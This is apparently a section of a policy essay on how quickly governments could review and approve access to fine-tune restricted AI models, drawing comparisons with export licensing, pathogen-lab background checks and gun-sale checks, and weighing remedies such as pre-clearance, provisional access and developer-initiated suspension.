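Simpler forms and fewer checks would also make decisions faster. People who say that AI moves too quickly for government may mean that officials take too long to write a rule, to decide an application, or to cut off a customer who misuses a model. One of these can be slow while another is fast. Congress ordered an instant background check for gun buyers in 1993. The FBI didn't have the system running until 1998, but dealers now get most answers within minutes.

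### Writing the rules

Europe's AI standards are the best evidence that rule-writing is slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the AI Act. Companies needed them to prepare for the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards ran late, and the EU postponed the duties through an amending law that took effect in July 2026.

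| | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | August 2025, then late 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and accuracy, but none on who may fine-tune a model. A common test for customers would be a smaller job. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is less formal than a standard, took about nine months to write and came out ten weeks late. The DNA synthesis companies published their screening protocol the year they founded their consortium.

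Governments can also act quickly in a crisis. After someone mailed anthrax to American offices in the autumn of 2001, Congress passed a law on access to dangerous pathogens in June 2002, and the responsible agencies issued interim regulations that December, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). A working set of rules for customers was in place little more than a year after the attacks.

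Officials can act without a rule, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that hasty decisions tend to rest on thin evidence and political accident. They want the government to develop tests for open-weight models now, because officials who face a dangerous model without any tests may see no option except a ban. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. An agency that had already agreed on what a risky tuning request looks like could respond to a new model by adding it to a list, rather than inventing a policy under time pressure.

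### Deciding one application

American export licensing shows how slow case-by-case review can become. The United States Code's *Title 50* records Congress's view that officials should generally process a licence application within 30 days, but the binding limit is 90 days. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has nine days for a first look, and other agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes up to one committee and then another. The clock stops in a few situations, such as when the bureau is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

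The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* says that the roughly 30,500 applications the bureau processed in 2025 took an average of 62 days. The average in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. Critics of the current leadership cite this comparison, which appears in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) and in a letter to the bureau that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. But the bureau reports an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase seems to have come before the Trump administration took office.

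The average covers only applications that the bureau has finished with, so it leaves out long waits that haven't ended. The US-China Business Council found companies whose applications had been pending for one to two years. In early 2026, 56% of the exporters who answered a CSIS survey reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. The survey had 31 usable responses, two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry, and firms with a grievance were more likely to reply. It is good evidence that some applicants wait a very long time, but it can't reliably show how long the typical applicant waits.

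Suspicion of China explains only some of the waiting. Licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The letter to the bureau attributes the delays to staff losses of about 20% across the Commerce Department. In an NPR story, WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former employees said the bureau's head was so afraid of a wrong decision that he personally screened every application. Spending five minutes on each of 30,500 applications a year would take him about ten hours every working day.

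Several exporters also told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the last stage until the leadership settled its policy. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix this delay. For example, if officials hadn't decided whether a Chinese-owned hospital in Ohio may fine-tune a restricted model, its application could wait for a year after the reviewers had finished.

The FBI's background checks for pathogen work started with a large backlog, which later shrank. In November 2003, the FBI had 3,855 checks pending. Only 11% of applications had arrived by the deadline, nearly 4,000 had missing or unusable data, and the staff of the office doing the checks had fallen from 18 to 9, which cut its capacity from 1,200 checks a month to 500. By June 2004, it had 401 pending, and an average check took 45 days. A licensing office for fine-tuning would probably have a similar backlog at first, since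 its first applicants would all apply at once.

Registering a laboratory takes longer than clearing a person. In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program listed three new applications from laboratories and twelve still pending from earlier years, and it approved seven. Registering a hospital to fine-tune a model should be quicker because there are no freezers or airlocks to inspect, but officials would still have to review the hospital's security and data.

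Public offices can also run out of money. When Congress let funding lapse for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, export licensing slowed and some inspection reports on pathogen laboratories were delayed. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) still issued 88% of that year's reports within 30 business days. A private certifier funded by fees would have kept working, and it would also have a commercial reason to be quick.

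### Reviews and the pace of new models

A 43-day interruption is a long time in AI because leading models are soon overtaken. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in 2026 that the top model on its capabilities index had kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, someone who applied to fine-tune a new leading model on the day it came out would have had little or no time left before another model overtook it, under most of the review times above.

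| Review | Days | Days left of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's aim for export licences | 30 | 19 |
| Average export licence, fiscal 2023 | 38 | 11 |
| Average pathogen background check, 2004 | 45 | 4 |
| Average export licence, 2025 | 62 | None |
| Legal limit for export licences | 90 | None |

Suppose that on the day the leading model is released, a bank applies to fine-tune it, and officials take 60 days to review the application. By the time they approve it, a better model has typically been out for 11 days. The bank can apply again for the better model, but the same thing will probably happen. If each approval covers only one model, the bank will rarely be able to fine-tune the leading one.

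If the bank were approved for a whole class of models, such as all models above a certain level of cyber ability, it would have to wait only once. The approval could last three years, as a pathogen clearance can. If the leading model changed every seven weeks, that would cover about 22 changes. The office could spend 60 days reviewing the bank's ownership, staff and security, which change slowly, and do a shorter check on each set of training data.

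Delay harms fine-tuning less than the seven-week figure suggests. A model is still useful after another overtakes it, and a bank that uses one to sort complaints may not care which is ahead. Developers also wait before allowing fine-tuning. Google Cloud opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to fine-tuning about eleven weeks after releasing it, so a 60-day review that began on release day would have finished first. The figure matters more to people who need the best model, such as a security team racing attackers who may soon have an equally good one.

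### The costs of waiting and of haste

For such a team, a slow approval can be as bad as a refusal. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used Mythos privately to find and repair flaws in their software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been all that defenders needed. A water company that spent those weeks waiting for approval would have gained nothing from it. The harm to research is less dramatic, but a hospital group studying drug-resistant infections might lose a grant or a research assistant while it waits, and patients might get a useful test later.

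Slow reviews also favour applicants with connections. Several exporters told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal ties to officials just to find out what was happening to their applications, something small firms can't easily do.

Nearly everyone who has to wait would pass. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) reports 88,536 completed checks since the pathogen programme began and 500 people barred, or about 0.6%. If 1,000 new applicants for fine-tuning each waited 45 days and six failed, the other 994 would wait about 122 years in total, or roughly 20 years for each person stopped.

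That may be justified for anthrax, but it would be absurd for a model that can only write discharge letters. The failure rate is also only a rough guide to danger. Of the 18 people barred in 2024, seven were in the United States illegally, which doesn't mean they were terrorists. On the other hand, the check may deter dangerous people from applying, and the figures don't include them.

A wrong approval is most harmful when nobody can repair the damage in time. If a fine-tuned model gave someone workable instructions for a biological weapon in one afternoon, cancelling the account the next morning would achieve very little. For a model that could do this, a 60-day review seems worth the delay.

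### Cutting off access after misuse

A closed model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, so the operator can switch off a customer's tuned version within minutes. It can also take milder steps, such as the rate limits and updated safeguards that Toh and Jain list.

Once a customer has the weights, none of these steps works on the customer's copy. A court could order the customer to delete the file, but nobody could check every disk that might hold a copy. An office that permits a developer to hand over weights should therefore treat the decision as permanent, even if the licence has an expiry date.

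Even when a model is hosted and can be shut off quickly, someone first has to notice the misuse and decide that it is serious. If the developer takes three months to notice that a customer is writing malware, it hardly matters whether the shutdown takes a minute or a day. Noticing misuse depends on the developer even if a regulator or standards body makes the decision, because the developer has the logs. Shutting off the model also can't recall what it has already produced.

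### Ways to shorten the wait

Deadlines can speed up decisions if there are consequences for missing them. Some export licence applicants have waited more than a year despite a 90-day limit, and they have few ways to enforce it because the export law is exempt from most court review. CSIS suggests that an oversight body publish how well the bureau keeps to its timetable, which would at least embarrass the bureau when it is late. Deadlines should also cover the time until the applicant can start work. Lavinda, whose university left her request unanswered after the developer had given her a workspace, proposes that access programmes record the time to first use as well as the number of awards.

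A law could go further and treat an overdue application as approved. In American background checks for gun sales, the dealer may usually go ahead if the FBI hasn't answered within three business days. In 2015 the FBI failed to finish checking Dylann Roof in time, and a dealer sold him the pistol he used to kill nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI's director said afterwards that a completed check would have stopped the sale. Default approval removes protection in the cases officials find hardest, since those tend to take longest.

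Treating an overdue application as refused avoids that risk, but it lets officials reject people by doing nothing. They wouldn't have to give a reason, and the applicant couldn't tell a refusal from a lost file. This rule makes sense only for the most dangerous models, and only if the applicant can ask someone else to decide an unanswered application.

Pre-clearing institutions would save more time than either default. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that a person cleared at one laboratory can work at others without a new background check. In July 2024 the FBI was continuously monitoring 10,736 cleared people, and it receives an automatic notice when one is arrested. A cleared university could likewise fine-tune one restricted model after another, with the developer reporting anything suspicious.

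Pre-clearance removes the separate review of each project, and it suits large institutions better than a start-up with no record. The government can also withdraw it. Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China used to receive some American equipment without individual licences, but in 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security called this a loophole and began requiring licences. An institution that had built its work around a standing approval to fine-tune could similarly have to apply for each project again after an election.

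With provisional access, applicants could start work before the review ends. The United States allowed this during the pathogen backlog of 2003, when researchers who already worked with the agents and had sent in complete forms and fingerprints could keep working until the FBI finished its check. A new applicant for fine-tuning might start with a less capable model, a small dataset and a few named users, and the developer could test the tuned model before anyone used it. The drawback is that a dangerous applicant has access for a while, and a patient one will behave well until the restrictions end. Close monitoring would also expose a hospital's data to more people. Provisional access is a sensible risk for hosted models whose misuse would do harm gradually, but a bad idea where one session could be enough for a catastrophe. It can't work if the customer receives the weights.

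The last remedy would speed up refusals by letting a developer that sees signs of misuse suspend a tuned model at once. The developer would then send the evidence to a public reviewer, who would have perhaps ten days to confirm or reverse the suspension. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that the government or outside evaluators are ready to test new models at scale, but reviewing one customer's records is a much smaller task. The customer would give up the right to a hearing before losing access, and a developer might invent a safety concern to hurt a competitor until the reviewer rules. To limit the damage, the law could require the developer to keep the tuned model and its logs, so that a wrongly suspended hospital could resume where it left off. During the review, its doctors could write discharge letters with the ordinary model.
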